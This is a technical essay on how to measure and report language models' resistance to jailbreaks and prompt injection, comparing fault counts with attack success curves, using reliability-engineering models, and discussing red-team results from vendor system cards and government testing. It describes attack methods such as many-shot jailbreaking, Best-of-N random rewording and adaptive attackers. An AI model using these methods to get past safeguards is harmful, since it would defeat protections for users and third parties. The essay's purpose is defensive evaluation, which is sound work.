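The ordinary sampling formula for language models gives every token a nonzero probability, so almost any harmful answer remains possible even when no attempt has produced it. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes an alternative called sparsemax, which can set the probability of low-scoring tokens to exactly zero.

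A more familiar method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to make up a chosen share of the total probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gives the word "is" a probability of 96% after "My name". A 95% cutoff would therefore keep "is" and discard everything else, even though other continuations are sensible.

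Similarly, a cutoff could remove every token that would begin a harmful answer to one prompt. But a small change in wording alters the scores, so for the next prompt the software may keep a token it discarded for the first. For an attack that varies the prompt, $p$ is zero only if every variation the attack can generate has zero chance of success, which no finite set of failed attempts can establish.

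*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares one answer per harmful query, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. With one answer, all but one model responded harmfully to fewer than 1.6% of queries. With more samples, the number of queries with at least one harmful answer rose steadily for every model. An automated judge scored the answers, so false positives may account for part of the rise.

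It is therefore more useful to ask how small $p$ is than whether it is zero. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) defines the problem this way, as whether a model can produce a jailbroken answer with a likelihood above a chosen threshold under a stated sampling method. The right threshold depends on the number of attempts. If $p$ is one in a million, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but ten million attempts across all attackers would almost certainly produce at least one success.

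## Accounting for fixes and for attackers who change method

Fault models and attack success curves have matching equations because both describe first successes. Reliability growth models also assume that programmers remove each fault they find, that testers keep choosing inputs in the same way, and that time measures how much stress the program has been under. All three assumptions can fail for a language model under attack.

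### A flattening curve without any repair

In ordinary debugging, failures become rarer because programmers remove the faults that cause them. A Best-of-N test, the repeated random attack of Hughes and colleagues, does not change the model. Its success curve flattens because the attack has already succeeded on the easy goals.

In the example with 159 goals, the first round of attempts breaks about 14 goals, but one more round after the first 100 breaks only about 0.16 new ones. This drop doesn't show that the model has improved, because if the jailbreak tester started again, the first round would still break about 14 goals. In debugging, an engineer would have good reason to think that the program had improved if new faults became ninety times rarer.

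Testers therefore have to separate the rate of new successes from the rate of harmful answers. If the tester keeps attacking every goal, including the broken ones, 9.1% of attempts succeed throughout the test. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) adds that when nobody repairs a system, using a weakness again may take an attacker little effort, so breaches come in clusters.

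### Partial fixes

A developer who learns about a jailbreak can block the exact prompt, but that barely changes $p$ if many other wordings also work. Retraining has a broader effect, though it usually makes harmful answers less likely rather than impossible.

Suppose retraining cuts every $p$ in the example to a tenth of its value. Compare this with a different fix that makes 28 of the 159 goals impossible to achieve, whatever their difficulty, and leaves the others alone. The expected numbers of broken goals are:

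| Attempts per goal | Before any fix | Every $p$ cut tenfold | 28 goals made unbreakable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 65 | 13 | 53 |
| 100 | 117 | 63 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 142 | 117 | 117 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 142 | 125 |
| 100,000 | 156 | 152 | 129 |

If a fix cuts every $p$ tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get the same result. This fix looks excellent in a single-attempt test, but at 1,000 attempts it lowers the number of broken goals only from 142 to 117. A fix that makes 28 goals unbreakable looks weak in a single-attempt test but also results in 117 broken goals at 1,000 attempts. Beyond 1,000 attempts, the second fix is better because the number of broken goals can never exceed 131.

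A fault count cannot properly record the tenfold cut. All 159 goals remain breakable, so the count is unchanged even though the model is clearly harder to attack. The worst-case bound of Bishop and Bloomfield fails too. After 100 attempts, it caps each fault's contribution to the chance of failure on the next attempt at 0.37%. A goal with a $p$ of 50% would be broken almost immediately, and if the repair only cut its $p$ to 5%, its contribution would be more than ten times that cap.

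### Telling a plateau from a slow tail

Making goals unbreakable produces a curve that levels off. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that, for computer systems in general, the chance of resisting an attack might likewise approach a value above zero as the attacker's effort grows without limit. They thought it plausible that an attacker would believe this.

It takes a large budget to confirm such a plateau. Imagine a tester who does not know about the 28 unbreakable goals and has results for up to 100 attempts per goal. Littlewood's fault model, with an $\alpha$ of about 0.25 and no unbreakable goals, can match the results at 10 and 100 attempts exactly:

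| Attempts per goal | Curve with 28 unbreakable goals | Slow tail, no unbreakable goals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 53 | 53 |
| 100 | 96 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 139 |

Even at 1,000 attempts, the gap of six goals is about as large as chance could produce. The curves look alike because a goal with a $p$ of 0.01% usually survives 1,000 attempts, as an unbreakable goal always does. So a developer who claims to have eliminated a weakness needs evidence about how the fix works, such as proof that the system no longer has access to the information an attacker wants.

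### Whether defenses shift the curve or change its slope

Cutting every $p$ by the same factor shifts the curve to the right without changing its final slope. If the survivors follow a power law with an exponent of 0.4, a tenfold cut multiplies the number of survivors by $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, at any large budget. To change the slope, a defense has to change how difficulty is distributed among the hardest goals.

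The best-known evidence on this question comes from a different kind of attack. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled a single prompt with made-up examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and put the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack did not work at all with five examples but worked consistently with 256. They fitted the curve

$$-E[\log P(n)] = Cn^{-s}+K$$

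where $P(n)$ is the probability of a particular harmful answer after $n$ examples, $E$ is the average over requests, and $C$, $s$ and $K$ are constants.

Ordinary safety training, whether it used model answers or rewards, made the harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained few examples. It did not reduce $s$, which measures how quickly further examples helped, so an attacker could make up for the training with a longer prompt. If $K$ is zero and training doubles $C$, for instance, the attacker needs $2^{1/s}$ times as many examples, which is four times as many when $s$ is 0.5. Training aimed at this attack also failed to stop it when the prompt was long enough. Schaeffer, one of the researchers, reports more success with a defense that modified the prompt, which in one case reduced the attack's success from 61% to 2%.

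In this result, $n$ is the number of examples in one prompt, and $s$ describes how the model learns from them. The slope in a Best-of-N test comes instead from differences between goals, so training could change one slope and not the other. The result therefore doesn't show that defenses never change the slope of any attack curve, though people sometimes cite it that way.

There is less evidence on repeated attempts, and it is more mixed. When Hughes and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breaking, the defense changed the slope somewhat as well as the level. This is hard to interpret because the undefended model's curve was not a power law. The majority-vote defense that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved much like a shift, which an attacker could offset with about one and a half times as many attempts. Their screening program, which failed on only ten goals, produced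 something closer to a plateau, but only up to 100 attempts and for one way of varying the prompt.

Biroli gives the clearest example of training that changed both the level and the spread. Before Qwen2.5-7B was trained to follow instructions, its fitted values of $p$ centered on 49%, and about two-thirds of goals lay between 35% and 67%. After that training, the center was 1.2%, and about two-thirds of goals lay between 0.2% and 7%. The exact levels are unreliable, because Biroli set the strength of the attack separately for each model and used Granite Guardian's verdicts, many of which were wrong on the 3B model. But the spread on a logarithmic scale grew more than fivefold, and a shift in level alone would have left it unchanged.

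### The spread of difficulty a defender should want

Biroli argues that against an attacker with a large budget, a developer should not aim to make all goals about equally hard to achieve, even though this would keep any request from being an easy target. If difficulty varies widely, some goals will be far harder than the typical one, and the attacker will still fail to achieve those.

The effect is easy to calculate for two imaginary models. Both have a median $p$ of 1% and a log-normal distribution of difficulty, with standard deviations for $\ln p$ of 0.5 and 2. The shares of broken goals are approximately:

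| Attempts per goal | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 11% | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 89% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The wide spread is worse at ten attempts and better at 1,000, much as the ranking of two attacks can reverse when the budget grows. In Biroli's fits, for example, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had similar typical values of $p$, about 5% and 6%, but the spread was nearly three times as wide for Llama.

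The wide spread's disadvantage at small budgets depends on holding the median fixed. With a median of 1%, the average $p$ is roughly 7% for the wide spread and 1.1% for the narrow one, so more first attempts succeed against the wide one. If the two models had the same average $p$ instead, the wider spread would leave at least as many goals unbroken at every budget. The chance that a goal survives $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which curves upward as a function of $p$, so spreading out the values of $p$ around a fixed average cannot lower the average chance of survival.

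Biroli's advice also treats all goals as equally harmful. A developer would accept weak resistance to requests for rude jokes in exchange for strong resistance to requests about weapons, but not the reverse. A wide spread is useful only if the hardest goals are also the most harmful, which ASR@N does not measure.

### When the pattern of use changes

Reliability models assume that the mix of inputs stays the same. A fault's rate depends on how often the program runs the faulty code, so a change in use can make a rare fault common. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) extends the worst-case bound to cover such changes. If a block of code runs $q$ times per test and $q'$ times per use, the bound for a fault in that block is multiplied by $q'/q$. Assuming that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, one can average these factors over the whole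 program, weighted by block length.

Suppose a program has ten lines that always run, followed by one of two branches of ten lines each. If tests take one branch 99% of the time but users take the two equally often, the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often in use as in testing, and the bound for the whole program becomes about 17 times worse. If the tests had split evenly and the users 99 to 1, the bound would not have changed, because the higher risk in one branch would exactly offset the lower risk in the other. Bishop calls this fair testing, but shows that loops and shared subroutines make it hard to achieve in real programs.

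Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat the case in which no test has failed. They divide inputs into classes. If $n_i$ tests of class $i$ all passed, and the class makes up a share $u_i$ of real use, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure is about

$$\max_i \frac{3u_i}{n_i}$$

provided that the class with the largest ratio had at least three tests. In their example, 3,000 clean tests in the right proportions give a limit of 0.1%. One class received only six of those tests because it was expected to make up 0.2% of use. If its share turned out to be 10.2%, the exact limit would be 4%, forty times higher. Adding 300 tests of that class in advance would have kept the limit to about 0.22%.

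For jailbreaks, the classes can be attack techniques. Suppose a tester makes 2,970 attempts at a goal with random alterations and 30 with another technique, and all fail. For attackers who use the same mix, $p$ is below about 0.1%. For attackers who use only the second technique, just those 30 attempts are relevant, and the upper limit on $p$ is 9.5%. The attempts set no limit on $p$ for techniques the tester never tried.

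Ordinary users also change how they use a system, but attackers have an incentive to move toward whatever the testers neglected. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all possible attacks beforehand, even in principle, because attackers sometimes invent new ones. They conclude that security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability models require. Testers can still follow Bishop and Povyakalo's advice to give every known technique a minimum number of attempts, instead of allocating them according to each technique's current popularity.

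### Attackers who learn from refusals

In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker learns nothing from a refusal and draws each new prompt afresh from the same distribution. If a person instead reads the refusal and rewrites the request, each attempt has its own chance of success, which depends on what came before.

Littlewood and colleagues identified two opposing effects. Attackers are likely to try their best ideas first, so the chance of success per unit of effort falls as the good ideas run out. But they also learn about the system from their failures, which raises that chance. Both effects can be large even under modest assumptions.

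Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance per attempt at one goal and learns enough to double it after every ten refusals. The attacker then has a 96% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, compared with 39% if the chance per attempt stayed at 1%. Suppose another attacker's first idea has a 10% chance of working, and each further idea is half as likely to work as the one before. This attacker has only about a 19% chance of ever succeeding. On a graph, this would look like a plateau caused by unbreakable goals, even though every attempt had some chance of success.

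When attackers learn from their attempts, the risk also depends on how a given number of attempts is divided among them. If attempts are independent draws with the same $p$, five people making ten attempts each have the same chance of at least one success as one person making fifty. With the doubling in the first example, five people who do not talk to each other have a 39% chance between them, while one person working alone has a 96% chance. Littlewood and colleagues raise the open question of which division of effort system owners should fear most.

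The two effects might roughly cancel, in which case a constant chance of success per unit of effort would be a fair approximation. An owner who faces a long series of different attackers who each give up early might also see a nearly constant rate. Both possibilities need to be tested by experiment, and measuring a curve with random alterations is not enough to test them. When attackers adapt, it is safer to follow Kaur's rule of counting a whole campaign as one trial, and to use different attackers for each trial.

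### Effort in place of time

Software engineers usually measure exposure by the time a program has been running. Littlewood and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for deliberate attacks, because a system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They propose using the attacker's effort, $e$, instead. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

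$$R(e)=\Pr(E>e)$$

the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort $e$. The corresponding hazard rate, $-R'(e)/R(e)$, is how likely a breach is per further unit of effort, given that none has happened yet. An attack success curve already has this form. With attempts as the unit of effort, the share of survivors after $N$ attempts is $R(N)$, averaged over goals.

To estimate the chance of a breach within a year, a developer needs to know both how well the system resists attack and how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating these as separate questions. The amount of effort depends on who is interested in attacking the system, and may change suddenly.

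Effort includes things that elapsed time doesn't measure. An attacker can study a system offline, practice on a different one, or offer a bribe, whose size affects the chance of success even though no time passes. Failed attempts can also be valuable. Someone who has tried $m$ of $n$ possible passwords without success has a $1/(n-m)$ chance with the next one, and could sell the list of failed passwords to another attacker.

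Effort is difficult to express as one number, because that number would have to combine money, time, skill and experience so that equal amounts of effort gave any attacker the same chance of success. Littlewood and colleagues called their proposal tentative and suggested testing it by having cooperative attackers target a real system.

### Experiments with student attackers

Some of the same researchers ran such a test at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and described it in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). They asked final-year computing students to break into a network of 22 Unix workstations that other people were using normally. Thirteen students took part over seven weeks. For each attack and each breach, they filled in a form recording the time they spent and what they thought they had gained, while the system logged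 their commands.

The students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, but the researchers concluded that these totals meant little. Some students counted a two-step intrusion as one attack and one breach, and others as two of each. Some reported a breach only when they had gained full control of a machine. Counting distinct jailbreaks raises the same problem.

Effort was also hard to measure. One password-guessing program ran on 22 machines in parallel for about 24 hours and found seven passwords. Its effort could be counted as 24 hours of elapsed time, more than 500 machine-hours, or a comparatively small amount of human work. The program was also publicly available, so the student did not have to write it. All nine students who tried the most common attack succeeded, but their working times differed greatly because some knew exactly what to do and others had to consult manuals.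 Several students left out the time they spent planning. The researchers could often separate the kinds of effort but found no way to combine them.

Later work on intrusion experiments was more encouraging. Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, suggest that attackers go through three phases. At first they are learning about the system, and their few breaches are mostly luck. Then they apply standard methods, and success becomes much more likely. When those methods run out, they have to invent new ones, and breaches become less frequent. While attackers were using standard methods, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as reliability models assume.

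If this pattern holds for people attacking language models, a fault model may describe the middle of a campaign reasonably well but fail at the beginning and end. A rate that rises before it falls also violates Miller's condition that the rate of new finds must decline from the start. But the evidence comes from students attacking computer systems of the 1990s, who could use well-known methods with little to stop them. Attackers facing a model already hardened against published jailbreaks might spend most of their time in the innovative phase, for which these experiments provide the least evidence.

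In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche avoided the need to observe attackers by mapping the known weaknesses of a large working system as a graph and calculating how hard it would be for an attacker to exploit them. This method requires a list of weaknesses, which testers of language models usually lack.

### Attempts, money and expert hours

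Attempts are the easiest unit to count and reproduce, and they work well for comparing models under one automated attack, but badly for comparing different attacks. Anil and colleagues used prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens, as many as in 1,400 requests of 50 tokens each, yet each of those prompts would count as one attempt. Even within one attack, some attempts may take more effort than others. Biroli finds that sampling several answers to one altered prompt at first helps the attacker about as much as altering the prompt each time, and only later brings diminishing returns. Which method takes less effort depends on how the attacker produces the alterations.

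Measuring an attack's cost in dollars puts short and long prompts on the same scale, and can include the cost of the attacker's computers. The total can also be compared with what the attacker stands to gain, much as cryptographers have long compared the cost of breaking a code with the value of the data. A cost in dollars needs a date, because prices change, and a list of what it covers. A tester's costs include the automated judge. An attacker who can recognize a useful answer would not need one, though reading thousands of answers takes time.

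Attacks by hand mainly take labor, so expert hours are the natural unit of effort. The number of hours depends heavily on the expert, as the Chalmers experiment showed, and people forget to report time spent on planning and dead ends. A tester can reduce these problems by recording hours as the work happens, including those spent on failed campaigns, and by describing what the experts knew beforehand and which existing tools they used.

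Hours also measure the effort of finding an attack much better than the effort of reusing it. If an expert needs 40 hours to find a technique that then works on 10% of attempts, the next person who learns of it needs about ten attempts on average. If a report gives only one of these figures, the right choice depends on whether the technique is likely to spread. It is more informative to give both the hours needed to find the attack and a success curve for the attack once it is known.

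## Choosing between a count and a curve in a report

Red-team results usually have to support a decision, and the best summary depends on which decision it is.

The practical argument for counts is that a manager can assign a flaw to an engineer, set a deadline and check whether the repair worked. A manager can't do any of this with "74% at 100 attempts". A list of flaws also separates causes. A gap in a screening program and a weakness in the model's training need different repairs, but both raise the same attack success curve.

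A count depends on how testers group the jailbreaks they find and on when they stop looking. It also stays the same when a repair makes a jailbreak rarer without eliminating it.

A curve shows the attack success rate at each number of attempts. Apart from random variation, the value at 100 attempts is the same whether the tester stopped there or went on to 10,000, so two teams with different budgets can compare results over the range they share. But a curve applies to one attack and one list of goals, and an engineer can't tell from it what to repair. A developer could also lower the whole curve without changing the model, by adding goals that the model already resists well.

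### Whether to release a model

Before a release, a developer needs to know what attackers could achieve in the number of attempts they are likely to make. This requires an attack success curve, plotted separately for the most harmful goals. In the running example, the attack succeeds on 117 of 159 goals within 100 attempts each. If only 20 of the 159 goals would cause serious damage if achieved, the developer needs to know how many of those 20 are among the 117.

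Setting the limit before the test, for example "attacks succeed on at most 5% of the most harmful goals within 1,000 attempts", makes it harder to pick a number of attempts at which the model looks good. A short list of goals supports only limited conclusions. Even if attacks fail on all 20 goals in a test, they might succeed on up to 14% of similar goals, at 95% confidence.

A count can still be grounds for delaying a release, since one dependable jailbreak for weapons help may be reason enough. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This is a count of zero, and the summary doesn't give the number of attempts or hours alongside it.

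The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records how long experts took to find universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested, so the count no longer distinguishes between systems, but the time still does. For biological misuse, one system took an expert 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. The report describes this as about 40 times the effort, but the expert used a publicly known technique on the first system and had to develop a new one for the second.

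The time needed to break safeguards also depends on the kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testing took 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who reported only one figure, or an average, would give a misleading picture of the model.

### Which of two defenses is stronger

A fair comparison between models uses whole curves, measured with the same goals, attacks and judge. Whether a model was broken at least once is not a useful comparison when the total effort is large. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with prompt injection. The participants hijacked every model at least once,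 but the number of successes differed sharply between models.

The ranking can also depend on the attack. For the Fable 5.1 card, the security firm Gray Swan tested prompt injection in coding tasks with Shade, a program that refines its attacks on the basis of earlier results. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, then repeated the test with a stronger version of Shade. The results for models with thinking enabled and without special screening for injections were:

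| Model | Attempts that succeeded, original Shade | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, stronger Shade | Scenarios broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker and worse against the stronger one. In the stronger test, the scenario counts are almost useless for ranking the models because the attacker succeeded in nearly every scenario within 200 attempts, but the per-attempt success rates still differ. Anthropic calls both tests highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios.

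The figures also partly measure an older model, Opus 4.8. When a screening program suspects a cyberattack, it passes the request from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. In the original test, it did this for 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded. The combined result is the relevant one for a customer, but it would mislead a researcher studying Fable 5.1.

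When successful attacks are rare, per-attempt rates and scenario counts can rank models differently. In tests where the model operated a graphical interface, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, while five succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks better by per-attempt rate, but Opus 5 looks better by the number of scenarios with a successful attack. Anthropic treats the difference in rates as noise, which seems right.

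Testing both defenses on the same goals makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose an attack breaks 117 of 159 goals under one defense and 107 under the other, within 100 attempts per goal. If each defense had faced its own random sample of goals, the gap would be about 1.2 standard errors, which often happens by chance. If both faced the same goals, with difficulties like those in the running example, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, because differences between the samples would no longer add to the error.

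### Which flaws to fix first

An engineer choosing what to repair needs a list with the severity and success rate of each attack, which an average leaves out. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), testers tried to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet into doing five unwanted tasks. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Stealing the files worked less often than average, though it would do far more damage. Running a malicious script was both dangerous and likely to succeed, so it is an obvious problem to fix first.

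CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rates for individual tasks also changed a good deal, so priorities based on single attempts might have been in the wrong order.

The list should also record which goals each technique breaks. Suppose technique A breaks 60 goals and technique B breaks 50, with 45 goals in common. Repairing A alone would protect only 15 goals, and repairing B alone only 5, but repairing both would protect 65. An engineer who looked only at the ASR after the first repair might wrongly conclude that the repair had hardly worked.

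Grouping jailbreaks into distinct techniques is easier in some settings than others. No one has found families among the random alterations used by Hughes and colleagues. CAISI, however, reports that the hijacking contest produced families of attacks that often worked across scenarios and models, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. If so, fixing that weakness might stop a whole family of attacks.

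### How much remains undiscovered

For a fixed list of goals and a fixed attack, the curve gives a usable estimate of how many more goals the attack will break with more attempts. In the running example, 42 goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts each, and the fitted distribution predicts that the attack will break about 25 of them by 1,000 attempts each.

Neither a count nor a curve covers techniques that nobody has tried. In the same 2025 tests, the strongest existing attack hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had not used during development. Extrapolating the old attack's curve would not have predicted this. Willison (2026), a software developer, similarly writes that 6,000 failed attempts in a public prompt-injection challenge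 are no guarantee against "someone with a more sophisticated approach".

A fault model could estimate the total number of techniques from a list of known ones, but the estimate would depend heavily on the model's assumption about rare faults. Reporting the discovery record is safer: how many distinct techniques the experts found, how many hours into the search they found each one, and how long they kept searching after the last. Finding six techniques in the first 20 hours and none in the next 80 is a different result from finding six spread evenly over 100 hours, even though the count is the same.

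### Combining a count with the effort

The simplest compromise is a count at a stated budget, such as "117 of 159 goals broken within 100 attempts each". It is easy to understand and lets another team repeat the test, but it gives only one point on the curve. Almost no goals may break at a low budget, and almost all may break at a high one, as in the stronger Shade test. Reporting counts at two or three budgets, each ten times the last, avoids most of this problem.

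Another option is to fix the share of goals and report the budget needed to break it. Consider again the two imaginary fixes from the running example, one that cut every $p$ to a tenth of its value and one that made 28 goals unbreakable:

| Share of goals broken | Attempts per goal before any fix | Every $p$ cut tenfold | 28 goals made unbreakable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 18 | about 180 | 35 |
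| 90% | about 1,200 | about 12,000 | never |

This measure suits attackers and defenders who think in costs, since multiplying the budget by the price of an attempt gives the cost of the attack. Which fix looks better depends on the share chosen. The tenfold cut is clearly better at 50%, but the other fix is better at 90%, because it keeps the attack from reaching that share. The higher the share, the more likely it is that the budget is a forecast rather than a measurement, so a report should mark which it is. If a test stops at 1,000 attempts without reaching the target share, "more than 1,000 attempts" is a good result to report.

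For engineers, the most useful compromise is a list of distinct flaws with a measured probability beside each. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) reports that Anthropic added a screening program to Fable 5 that blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Listing that figure is more informative than marking the flaw as fixed. If each case is an independent attempt and 1% get through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the screen.

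To keep such a list up to date, testers should repeat the same measurement after every repair and keep the old entries. A technique whose success rate has dropped from 30% to 1% can then stay on the list with its new figure, and testers will notice if a later version of the model raises the rate again. They should not add the probabilities together, because one attempt may exploit several flaws and several techniques may achieve the same goal.

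### Who reports success after several attempts

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic published more of this information than its main competitors. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents from around that time. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one prompt-injection benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on an internal test with known attacks. Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta had published none for repeated attempts. OpenAI and Google may have changed their practice in later cards.

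The September card for Fable 5.1 includes a short curve from a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the firm selected from public contests because they worked on many models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. These attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. The difference can be large, since more than half of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the stronger Shade test.

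The gap between this curve and an older one is not a valid measure of progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, also from a Gray Swan benchmark. However, Gray Swan updates its attacks, and Anthropic now leaves out models that were targets in the contests that supplied those attacks, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

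Even the Fable 5.1 card reports some repeated tests only as an average. In one, Anthropic gave a coding agent 61 malicious requests ten times each, and the underlying model refused 90.3% of the time, which leaves 59 of 610 runs without a refusal. The share of requests that got through at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 10%, if those runs came from only six requests, to 97%, if each came from a different request. Anthropic must have the data to calculate the actual share, and could report it in one more column of the table.

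In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed this card's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The newer card also has a section on prompt injection. Outside groups test Anthropic's models too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and states its unit clearly: 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, attacked with four families of automated jailbreak. The testers logged every attempt and had every apparent success judged a second time.

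### A model report

A complete statement of results can be quite short. Here is one for the running example, with an invented model and invented figures for the judge:

> The testers attacked Model X, as its vendor served it on December 1, with 159 harmful requests. They made 100 attempts at each request, 15,900 in all, and did not stop after a success. Each attempt used a new random alteration of the wording and one answer sampled at temperature 1. An automated judge flagged 1,520 answers, and two people read all of these and accepted 1,445 as harmful under the written rule in the appendix. Separately, the judge flagged 188 of 200 answers already known to be harmful. The attack produced a harmful answer for 9% of requests within one attempt (95% interval 7% to 11%), 41% within ten (35% to 46%) and 74% within 100 (66% to 80%), and never succeeded on the other 42 requests. A Beta distribution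 fitted to these results predicts 89% within 1,000 attempts (83% to 93%), and a log-normal distribution predicts about 93%. Neither forecast applies to other attacks, to attackers who learn from refusals, or to later versions of the model. The testers did not try to estimate the number of distinct flaws.

The intervals in the third paragraph treat the 159 goals as a random sample of similar requests. For someone interested only in these 159, the uncertainty is smaller, because it comes only from chance in the attempts. A report should make clear which kind of interval it gives.

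The interval for the Beta forecast accounts for uncertainty in both fitted parameters. The simpler method of Feng and colleagues, which treats the measured 74% as exact, would give an interval of 87% to 92%. Their free software, SABER, uses the number of successes and attempts for each goal to produce a forecast with an interval. It can also estimate the budget needed to reach a target ASR.

The log-normal figure comes from a curve matched to the results at 10 and 100 attempts. The curve gives 14% for the first attempt, against a measured 9%, but the forecast depends on the hardest goals, and the first attempt tells us little about those. The two forecasts differ by four points, so a reader who needs to know whether ASR@1,000 is above 90% would need more attempts at the 42 unbroken goals.

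### What another team needs to know

Another team can compare its own results with a published test only if the report states:

- The exact model, the date, and every safeguard that was active, including any fallback to another model and how often it occurred.
- The temperature and thinking settings, checked against what the system really did. Gray Swan found that runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier tests of the Claude 5 models had used thinking after all, because the default setting had changed.
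- The goals, how the testers chose them, and how harmful each one is.
- The attack and its version, and whether anyone developed or trained it on the same goals or the same model.
- What counts as an attempt, how many the testers made at each goal, and whether they stopped after a success.
- The rule for a success, the judge and its version, any cutoff, and how many answers people read.
- For attacks by hand, the hours spent, including those on failed ideas, and what the experts knew beforehand.
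- The number of successes and attempts for every goal.

The raw counts for each goal are more useful than any summary. With them, another team can calculate ASR at any budget up to the one tested, fit a different distribution, or leave out goals that its own list lacks. A developer can usually publish the counts even when the prompts have to stay private, because nobody can learn how to repeat an attack from them. The fitted parameters hold only for the chosen requests, attack, model and judge, as Feng and colleagues note.
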